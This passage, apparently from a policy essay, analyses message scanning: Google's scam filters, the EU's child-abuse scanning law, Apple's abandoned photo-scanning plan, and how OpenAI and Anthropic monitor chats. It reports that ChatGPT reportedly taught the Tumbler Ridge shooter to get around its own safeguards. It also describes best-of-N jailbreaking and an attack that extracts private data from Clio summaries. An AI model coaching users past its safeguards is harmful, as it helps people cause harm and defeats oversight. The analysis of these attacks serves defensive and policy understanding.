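Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer, wrote the reply on nadim.computer that likened the feature to a local spam filter. He had campaigned against Apple's 2021 plan to scan users' photos, but he thought Google's feature was fundamentally different because Apple had designed its system from the start to report matches. He considered Green's prediction pure speculation, though he found Olejnik's and Veale's worries about function creep "somewhat reasonable".

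Both sides made claims that can be compared with what Google has announced since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google announces warnings about nude images in Google Messages |
| November 2024 | Call scanning begins for test users in the United States |
| March 2025 | Scanning of texts begins in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, on by default |
| February 2026 | Call scanning reaches 12 countries and its first Samsung phones; text scanning reaches more than 20 countries |
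| October 2026 | Google announces notification scanning for eight more phone makers and optional cloud analysis of texts |
| December 2026 | Call scanning reaches 15 markets; scam checks on voicemail expand to seven more locations |

Kobeissi has been right about the call feature so far. Google still says, as it did in 2024, that the feature is off by default, analyzes calls on the phone, and sends no report to anyone. For the phone's owner, it works much like a spam filter.

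However, his defence depended on the AI running locally, and the cloud mode in Google Messages does not. Users have to opt in, and Google says it can't read what they send, so this is far from what Whittaker described. But anyone who accepted the feature in 2024 because nothing would leave the phone now has to decide whether to trust the sealed servers as well.

As the critics predicted, the scanning spread, going in about two years from calls on one brand of phone to texts, voicemail and other companies' chat apps. Most of this growth isn't function creep in the sense Koops defined, because the purpose is still to warn the owner about scams. The nudity warnings are a better example of a new purpose. Android Central's *Google Messages now has smarter detection to tackle tricky scam messages* reports that Google planned for one of the features it announced that month to be on by default for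 users under 18 and opt-in for adults. Even so, a warning about a nude image protects the person using the phone, which is quite different from searching for whistleblowers.

The step from warning to blocking that Olejnik describes has partly happened. Android now ends calls from bank impostors, and since December 2026 it has stopped users from opening its developer settings during calls with unknown people, because scammers talk victims into changing them. In both cases Android acts on who is calling, not what they say. Users can still choose whether reports about the content of their messages go to Google.

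The most serious objection concerns governments, and product announcements can't settle it. *More on Google listening to phone calls*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, warns that a court or government could order Google to listen for something else, such as the word "abortion", and report when it occurs. The order could apply to one person or an entire country, and it might be secret.

Android's public ledger makes a special version of an app easier to notice, which offers some protection against a secret order aimed at one person. It doesn't protect against a law that openly requires every phone or messaging service to scan. Such a law was already a real possibility when the dispute began. Lomas pointed out that, since 2022, the European Union had been considering a proposal that could force platforms to scan private messages for child abuse.

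## Scanning private messages for child abuse in Europe

Unlike a scam filter, which scans calls to warn the phone's owner, software that looks for child sexual abuse scans everyone's messages to protect children, who often have no part in the conversation. If it finds something, the user's name may go to the police. Asking for consent, as Google does with call scanning, wouldn't work here because an offender would leave the scanner off. Somebody other than the user therefore has to decide whether it runs, and the European Union has been arguing since 2022 about who that should be.

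The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers five companies that already scan private messages in the EU: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers. They check content on their own servers and report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse that forwards tips to police forces abroad. The companies pay for the scanning, and users get nothing in return. Because the scanning happens on company servers, it cannot cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt.

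### Known images, new images and grooming

The oldest method is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from verified abuse material. Some fingerprints, such as those made with MD5, change completely if a single pixel changes, while perceptual ones, such as those made with Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still match after small edits.

Companies use classifiers to find new abuse images. A classifier has to classify a picture as sexual or not and the person in it as a child or an adult, and people may disagree about both. Family beach photos and pictures taken for a doctor are obvious sources of error.

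Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, is harder still to recognise. A question like "are you home alone?" could come from a school friend, so the software looks for patterns across a conversation and for risk factors such as a large age difference. EU law also requires that software scanning text not be "able to deduce the substance of the content". It is hard to see how a modern language model could meet that condition, since its ability to follow a conversation is what makes it useful.

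Three companies gave the Commission error rates based on a substantial number of cases:

| Company | What the figure covers | Wrong flags, 2023 | Wrong flags, 2024 | What the company counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matching | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | All methods together | 0.32% | 0.12% | Decisions it reversed after an appeal |
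| Yubo | New images and grooming | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action |

Nobody reported separate rates for new images and for grooming. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, and LinkedIn found only three illegal items in two years.

Meta's rates look the best, but they are the least informative because Meta counts a flag as correct unless the user successfully appealed. In 2023 users appealed about 254,500 of 3.6 million decisions, or 7%, and Meta reversed about 11,600. Some users who didn't appeal may have been innocent but didn't know how to appeal or were too embarrassed to try. Google's method is better because its reviewers checked the flagged items, but its figures are based on fewer than 2,000 flags a year.

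These figures describe the software alone, and human reviewers should then catch some of its mistakes before anyone sends a report. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, points out that the figures leave out human review, but wrongly infers that the software is even less accurate than they suggest.

### A billion messages

All these rates are shares of flags, so they don't measure how often the software flags a harmless message, which matters a great deal when almost every message is harmless.

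Suppose people send a billion messages, of which 1,000 are illegal, and a classifier catches 99% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In most settings that would be an excellent classifier.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 1,000 | 990 |
| Harmless | 999,999,000 | 999,999 |

Only about one in a thousand flagged messages is illegal. Catching the ten illegal messages the classifier misses would barely change this. For half of the flagged messages to be illegal, its false positive rate would have to fall from about one in a thousand harmless messages to about one in a million.

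Human reviewers could sort the flags. On a service carrying a billion messages a day, checking the million flags at a minute each would take about 16,700 hours and require roughly 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. A large company could afford that, but strangers would be looking at a million harmless private messages every day. Many would be intimate, since the classifier is most likely to confuse those with abuse.

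Hash matching does much better because its task is easier. A harmless photo can resemble abuse in many ways, but it triggers a match only if its fingerprint is nearly the same as that of a picture on the list. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 illegal messages contain listed pictures, and the software finds 590 of them while wrongly matching one harmless message in 100 million. It then produces 590 correct flags and ten false ones. It also misses the other 400 messages, whose content isn't on the list, including any pictures of a child whom someone is abusing now.

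Microsoft's figures suggest that its scanning wrongly flags far fewer than 0.1% of harmless items. In 2024, the company checked 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or 2.7 per million. A tool with a 0.1% error rate would have flagged about 9.6 million harmless items. The 26,000 may exclude flags that reviewers had already rejected, but they are unlikely to have rejected millions.

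Yubo's results also look far better than those of the hypothetical classifier. If 13% of its flags were wrong, 990 correct flags would come with about 150 false ones, compared with a million for the hypothetical classifier. Grooming is probably much more common on an app full of teenagers than in a random billion messages, which would make a larger share of flags correct. A classifier that works tolerably on Yubo could therefore still be useless for scanning everyone's email. Yubo may also have set its software to flag only blatant cases. The Commission notes that companies can adjust this threshold, and that fewer false flags usually mean more missed abuse.

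### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

If servers can't read encrypted messages, the remaining option is client-side scanning, which checks messages on the user's device before encryption. Apple designed the best-known system of this kind, although it covered stored photos rather than messages.

Apple announced the plan in August 2021. When a user was about to upload a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the iPhone would compute the photo's fingerprint, compare it with a list stored on the phone in a form the user couldn't read, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could decrypt the results only after an account had collected about 30 matches. Its staff would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and, if they confirmed the matches, report the user to NCMEC. To stop a single government from adding pictures of, say, a protest, Apple promised to use only fingerprints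 that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied.

The threshold of 30 matches was a clever way around the base-rate problem. Suppose the software wrongly matches one photo in a million. If one match were enough to flag an account, Apple would wrongly flag about 1% of users with 10,000 photos. The chance of 30 independent false matches is practically zero, and Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion a year. But false matches may not be independent, since someone who takes 40 nearly identical photos of the same scene could get 40 false matches at once.

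Errors caused on purpose were a more immediate problem. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting algorithm from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. In principle, someone could have used this to incriminate people by sending them harmless-looking pictures. *Bugs in our Pockets* and other critiques also objected that only Apple's policy limited the scanner to this list and to uploads.

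Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, as critics of the plan had argued.

Apple did introduce another feature from the same announcement, Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures in their messages. The original version could also alert parents of younger children, but Apple removed this before release. In *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, Tsai (2025) wondered whether the feature would satisfy a European scanning law. A reader replied that it wouldn't, because it keeps children from seeing or sending nudity, whereas the law is meant to catch adults. Like Google's scam warnings, Communication Safety helps the phone's user without reporting to anyone.

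### A temporary law lapses and returns

In May 2022, while Apple's plan was on hold, the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan private messages for child abuse. Critics call it Chat Control. The EU still hasn't agreed on it, and meanwhile scanning has depended on a temporary exception to EU privacy rules.

Providers need an exception to scan private messages because the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. Since 21 December 2020 the directive has also covered webmail and messaging apps, which may not monitor messages without their users' consent. In 2021 the EU made an exception that let providers scan for child abuse, and it later extended the exception until 3 April 2026. The Commission wanted to extend it for two more years. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations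 on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), the talks collapsed on 16 March because members of the European Parliament insisted on changing the exception's scope, and the exception expired on 3 April.

Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, then got a new version of the interim rules through the chamber in July with what *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) calls a political manoeuvre. The Council, which represents the national governments, gave its final approval on 23 July (CADE Project, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). The permission now runs until 3 April 2028.

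The new law, whose text is in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), sets fairly strict conditions:

- Providers may not scan audio, or messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".
- A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. Matches with known images don't need this check.
- Providers must delete data at once if they find nothing suspicious, and within 12 months if they do.
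- They may keep suspicious material only for listed purposes, such as reporting it, blocking the account or handling the user's complaint.
- They must explain the scanning clearly to users and publish their error rates every year.

The words "will be applied" seem to exclude client-side scanning too, since it checks messages that the app will then encrypt.

Under these conditions, the scanning does better than Avast or Urban VPN on most of the questions one would ask about a protective tool. A provider that sold the scanned messages to advertisers would clearly break the law. But while providers can choose whether to scan, users can't opt out without leaving the service. According to the law itself, scanning interferes with the rights of all users, including those whose messages are never flagged. Users therefore depend on the limits on purpose and storage for the protection that their own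 control gives them with a scam filter, and a later law could loosen those limits.

### What the lapse tested

The exception lapsed for almost four months in 2026. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had warned that tips would fall drastically, and Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed "grave concerns", according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

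The number of tips fell slightly after the lapse rather than drastically. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, published figures from the German government and the BKA showing that the police still received more than 10,000 tips a month from NCMEC. The BKA said it could not link the drop specifically to the lapse, and that the number often fluctuates. Meister concludes that scanning doesn't need an EU law.

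But the companies had not stopped scanning when the permission expired. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced publicly that they would carry on, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. The lapse therefore can't show how many tips the police would lose if scanning ended.

Meister's conclusion about the law is also weaker than it looks. Two weeks earlier, in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026), he had written that the continued scanning had been illegal since April at the latest. If he is right, the tips kept coming because large companies broke the law, which is poor evidence that no new law is needed. Smaller companies may be less willing to take that legal risk. A Commission representative told the governments in November that legal uncertainty was keeping some providers from searching on a large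 scale across the EU.

An earlier gap in scanning was a better test of how many tips it produces. When the directive began to cover messaging apps in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU for several months, and NCMEC reported that tips concerning the EU fell by more than half. So scanning does produce a large share of the tips, but the drop doesn't show how many of them help a child.

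### Tips, crimes and children

Only slightly more than half of the NCMEC tips that reach the BKA are relevant under criminal law. The police therefore receive several thousand tips a month that may point to a crime, and nearly as many about people who have probably committed none. At Google's 2024 error rate of 0.54%, only 54 of 10,000 tips would be wrong.

The two figures measure different things. Google's reviewers check whether a picture is abuse material, while the German police check whether somebody may have broken German law. Teenagers who send each other nude pictures could trigger an accurate flag without committing an offence, and the EU's temporary law expressly lets each country decide how to treat consensual contact between young people. NCMEC also collects tips from many other companies, including some that report no error rates to the Commission. The BKA's figure is more relevant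 to someone who ends up in a police file.

Child-protection groups argue that without scanning, much of the abuse would stay hidden. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) cites the Internet Watch Foundation's view that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. It also quotes a coalition of child-rights groups that wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. NCMEC's figures help explain why. Its reports of grooming concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, while the number of files in its EU reports fell by half, from 5.24 million to 2.65 million. Part of that fall may be due to Meta, which began encrypting Messenger chats by default in late 2023. Grooming, which software detects least reliably, therefore makes up a growing share of the problem.

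The best evidence for these groups would be a count of children whom the police identified or rescued because of a scan, but Europe has no reliable count. The Commission asked governments how many children they had identified, but many answered late, some sent partial data and some sent none. Breyer complains that the Commission cannot attribute a specific number of convictions to the 708,894 reports made in 2024, and calls the system a dragnet with no proven benefit. The missing data leaves the benefit unproven but doesn't show that scanning is useless. Still, a government that wants permanent powers to scan should be able to produce a count of these children, and after five years of temporary law, failing to do so is harder to excuse.

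A count of rescued children would miss the benefit of removing pictures of past abuse. These pictures can circulate for years, and the people in them know it. Removing a copy helps the victim even if the police identified her long ago and cannot reach the person sharing it. This argument mainly supports hash matching, which also has the lowest error rates. It gives much less support to grooming detection, which is justified by stopping abuse before it happens.

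Scanning can also find very little. LinkedIn checked about 49 million images and videos from the EU in 2023 and 2024 and found three that were illegal. Anyone applying the proportionality test would probably judge LinkedIn and Meta differently, even though both companies scan under the same exception.

### The talks on a permanent law

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission have been negotiating the permanent law since December 2025 in meetings called trilogues. By late May 2026 they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, which would remove the most controversial part of the 2022 proposal. The remaining dispute is mostly about unencrypted private messages. The Parliament wants scanning to be compulsory, even though it worries more about privacy than the governments, which want scanning to be voluntary.

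| | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to scan | An authority, with a judge's approval | The provider |
| Whose messages | Those of suspects or suspect groups | Potentially everyone's |
| What the software may look for | Known material | At least nine governments want known material, new material and grooming; others want less |

The Parliament's version is milder for most users, because an order against a suspect leaves everyone else's messages alone. It would also avoid most of the base-rate problem, since illegal material is far more common among people whom the police already have reason to suspect. The governments doubt that it would achieve much, because the police can already demand a suspect's data from a provider and search it themselves. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026), the Council also fears that targeted searches would find less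 than voluntary scanning does today. That fear is reasonable, because a search limited to suspects can't discover an offender whom nobody suspects.

Like the Parliament, the Council's own lawyers object to scanning private communications without suspicion, which they consider unlawful. This spring they objected to a compromise text because it still amounted to a general search. They see no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Opponents say that voluntary scanning may not stay voluntary. A critic quoted by Tsai argues that the Council's text would reward or penalise services depending on whether they scan, which would make scanning a business expectation.

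At the trilogue on 29 September, negotiators agreed on the tasks of a new EU centre against child abuse but not on the rules for private messages. The Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had proposed a compromise based on "search plans". In these, providers would apparently have to describe their technology and safeguards and aim the scanning at parts of a service or, where possible, at individual users. Even Germany's negotiators weren't sure what the term meant. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), citing a Council document, reports that the Irish had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages, because some governments opposed orders against specific users and others opposed orders that led to indiscriminate scanning.

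In late November the protection of encryption came back into question. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked document on the latest negotiating positions. The German Bar Association says these include an Irish proposal to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. In its view, this could allow providers to introduce client-side scanning. The proposal wouldn't oblige them to, and WhatsApp or Signal could decline. But a provider that wanted to scan on users' phones, or came under pressure to, would no longer face a clear prohibition. The leak also shows that the terms of a provisional agreement can still change before the final text.

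Another idea under discussion would combine the two sides' demands by keeping voluntary scanning and adding broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, arguing that adopting both doesn't settle the choice between mass surveillance and targeted measures. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists published an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

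Breyer's headline was a prediction. The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate, but no result seems to have become public by 5 December. The Irish hope to finish the talks at the next trilogue on 8 December, though Reuter considers that far from certain. If the talks fail, the temporary law, which excludes encrypted messages, will continue to apply until April 2028.

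Providers that use the temporary law must publish their hits and error rates from 1 February 2027, and the Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028, as Alexandersson notes. A deal on 8 December would make scanning permanent before either the providers' figures or the evaluation is available.

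## AI companies that check chats for misuse

AI companies look for child abuse material too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The company also checks chats for threats, terrorism, weapons development and other illegal activity. People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a doctor or nobody at all, which made the chats Urban VPN copied worth collecting.

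A chatbot, unlike an encrypted messaging app, has to process a message to answer it, so the company running an ordinary service receives readable text whether or not it checks for misuse. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the company stores, whom it tells and what else it does with the text.

### From an automatic flag to the police

A hypothetical user spends several evenings complaining to ChatGPT about a former manager, then asks which entrance the staff use and when the guards change shift. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems, including classifiers, blocklists and larger models that can reason about context, should check what he writes. If they flag him, a trained reviewer should read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in his earlier behaviour.

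The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. After a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to prevent new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This doesn't require the user to have named a target, a weapon or a date, because OpenAI wants its staff to be able to act on less explicit signs.

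OpenAI treats users who talk about harming themselves differently from those who threaten others. ChatGPT directs the first group to crisis services, and OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. Gizmodo reported that an earlier version of the policy made much the same distinction, with police referrals only for threats to others.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, last updated in June 2026, allows much more sharing than this threshold suggests. OpenAI may share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, as long as the sharing complies with the law. The high threshold for calling the police is OpenAI's own practice, which it can change.

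Mistakes can be hard to correct. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the résumés of people who test computer systems by attacking them. The recruiter appealed, got a form reply, and doubted that a person had read the appeal. This is only the recruiter's side, but résumés full of hacking terms could plausibly cause a false positive.

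### How long a flagged chat lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's privacy policy and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Consumer chats | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
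| Flagged or banned for a violation | No fixed limit | Text for up to 2 years, classification scores for up to 7 |
| Used for training, with the user's permission | No fixed limit once de-identified | Up to 5 years, de-identified |

Temporary chats never appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

Anthropic's fixed limits are easier to check than OpenAI's open-ended one. But under them, Anthropic may keep a score marking a chat as dangerous for up to five years after deleting the text needed to check that score. That would make a late appeal difficult. Anthropic also allows itself to keep chats longer when necessary to combat violations, so its limits are not absolute.

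### Business customers and zero retention

When companies build software on OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps their prompts and the answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores neither after processing a request. Even then, it keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material so that a person can review them.

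In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the attempts are independent, 300 of them give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A system that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can't detect the series.

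Anthropic's staff can't normally read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as after an automatic flag. The system records every access in a log the reviewers can't alter. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a forum thread started by lebovic, includes Anthropic's promise not to use the data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety. One commenter objected that 30 days was a minimum, since Anthropic can keep flagged material for longer.

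Many businesses have promised their own clients that outsiders won't store their data, and OpenAI saw a business opportunity in this. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers' text stays on servers they control, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the text for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's on the day of the announcement.

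Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule less than three months after imposing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, as it stood in November, 30-day retention remains the default for these models, but eligible businesses can get zero retention for a limited time. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets those businesses keep the monitoring data in a cloud they control.

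If OpenAI's method catches misuse about as well as central storage does, Anthropic's original rule fails the necessity test. But OpenAI's method may well not work as well, because an employee who sees only an alert for serious hacking can't tell a criminal from a security tester, and the customer who could explain the alert may be the attacker. OpenAI can get around this problem by withdrawing zero retention from a specific customer for certain models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep flagged content and have people read it.

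Ordinary users have less bargaining power than businesses. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for ordinary users because the company was already storing their chats. Businesses got a less intrusive option within months, probably because they could take their money to a competitor.

### What Clio can and can't see

Anthropic also built a tool, Clio, for studying how people use Claude without having analysts read individual chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works:

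1. A language model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few chats, for example fewer than 50, or too few users.
4. A model writes a summary of each remaining cluster.
5. Another model grades the summary's privacy from 1, for text with direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for text with only general details.

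An analyst might learn that thousands of people asked for help disputing parking fines, but not who they were. If a new kind of scam appeared in enough chats, it could show up as a cluster before anyone had written a classifier for it.

Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) concludes that the combination of safeguards achieves "a high level of privacy protection". But the protection depends on models following instructions and on minimum cluster sizes. Clio doesn't provide the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that including or excluding any one person's data barely changes the published result.

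*CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from summaries of this kind, so the layers can fail. The minimum cluster size is a weak point in principle. Suppose the minimum is 50 chats and an attacker writes 49 that closely resemble what he thinks one person has asked. If Clio groups these with that person's chat, the cluster meets the minimum with only one genuine chat, and anything in the summary that the attacker didn't write must come from that person. The attacker would also need to see the summary and have enough accounts to meet any minimum number of users. The final grading might miss the leak too, since text without names can still identify someone.

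Clio is also the wrong tool for finding a dangerous individual. One person planning an attack is unlikely to form a cluster of 50, so the filter that protects privacy would probably remove the chat. Even if the chat were kept as part of a larger cluster, the analyst would need a link to the account, which would undo the anonymity. A company can use Clio to learn what to look for, but it still has to check individual chats to find the person.

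### Two propaganda campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used nearly 100 articles to spread its messages (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*).

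The chats contained evidence that outsiders would have struggled to get. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their work. Much of what the center published was original research by its employees, so software that detects AI-written text would have missed it. Metadata wouldn't have revealed the campaign's purpose.

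The effect of the bans is harder to judge. The Russian operators were already using VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on their country, and they could switch to another company's model. Exposing the center probably did more damage, because a front organisation is of little use once people know who runs it. OpenAI also shared information on both campaigns with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026).

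The operators had an incentive to exaggerate their success to their superiors, so OpenAI investigated the impact they reported. It found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. OpenAI is the main source for these claims and has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. Still, this is a stronger case for reading chats than a count of banned accounts, because journalists and governments can check the named organisation and articles against other evidence.

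### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for the "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided that the activity fell below its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. It contacted the RCMP only after the shooting, as Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports.

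*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, draws on press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed a user's activity and that some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The firm is hardly neutral, but OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged and banned the account, considered a referral and didn't make one. Its policy required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others for a referral. OpenAI also argued that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

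The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban with a second account, despite OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning. OpenAI discovered the account only after the RCMP released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the decision in June was reasonable. An attack eight months away may not have looked imminent, and nobody knows what the police would have done with a report. Much depends on what she wrote. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist has since revealed some of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026)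 reports that he found the chatbot taught her how to get around its own safeguards. If so, OpenAI's failure goes beyond not telling the police.

### What changed afterwards

In a letter to the Canadian government that month, OpenAI wrote that it would now tell the police about an account like the one it had banned in June 2025, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

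OpenAI announced that it referred more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company gave no baseline. OpenAI also didn't disclose how the cases ended, so the figure doesn't show how many people were dangerous.

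OpenAI reports that governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, about 73 a quarter, along with 28 emergency requests and 620 requests for other data such as account details. OpenAI now seems to approach the police more often than governments ask it for what people wrote, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request may cover several people.

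OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and it may pause the accounts of people who repeatedly trigger this. It has promised a first safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". A useful report would include the share of flags that reviewers rejected and the share of referrals that the police found worth pursuing.

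On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Should companies have a duty to warn?

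Sharma (2026) explains in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the lawsuit relies on a duty to warn the police that no court has yet applied to an AI company. A well-known California precedent applies to therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

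The argument for extending such a duty is that the company may be the only one to see the warning. Its staff can't visit the user or check whether she has a gun, but the police can, and they may already know about other incidents. Banning her without a referral can make matters worse, because she moves to another account or service and the company loses track of her. The harm that a referral might prevent can be severe, as in Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died.

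The argument against reporting users is that people who expect to be reported may stop talking. A chatbot might otherwise have calmed someone with violent thoughts or persuaded him to see a doctor. A chatbot company also knows its users less well than a therapist knows a patient. It has to pick out a few real threats among fiction, anger and dark jokes, which is the same base-rate problem that message scanning has.

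A hypothetical example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 100 people who would otherwise attack someone confide in a chatbot, and the conversation alone dissuades ten. If reports to the police stop another 20, reporting raises the number of people stopped from ten to 30, provided that everyone keeps confiding. Reporting would then do more good than harm unless over two thirds of the 100 stopped confiding. If the police could stop only two more, reporting would do net harm once more than a sixth stopped confiding.

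The real shares are unknown. The example also leaves out the much larger group of people who would never attack anyone but might lose a source of help or get a frightening visit from armed officers. OpenAI's separate treatment of suicidal users reduces that harm, but only for people who know about and trust it.

The argument for telling the police seems stronger in cases like the June account, which several employees had read and found alarming. A general legal duty to report is harder to design. If it applied only to what staff actually knew, companies could reduce their liability by reading fewer chats, but if it covered everything they should have known, they would have to search everyone's chats more thoroughly. Under either rule, companies will tend to report too much if they can be sued for staying silent but rarely for a mistaken report.

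### Training, advertising and court orders

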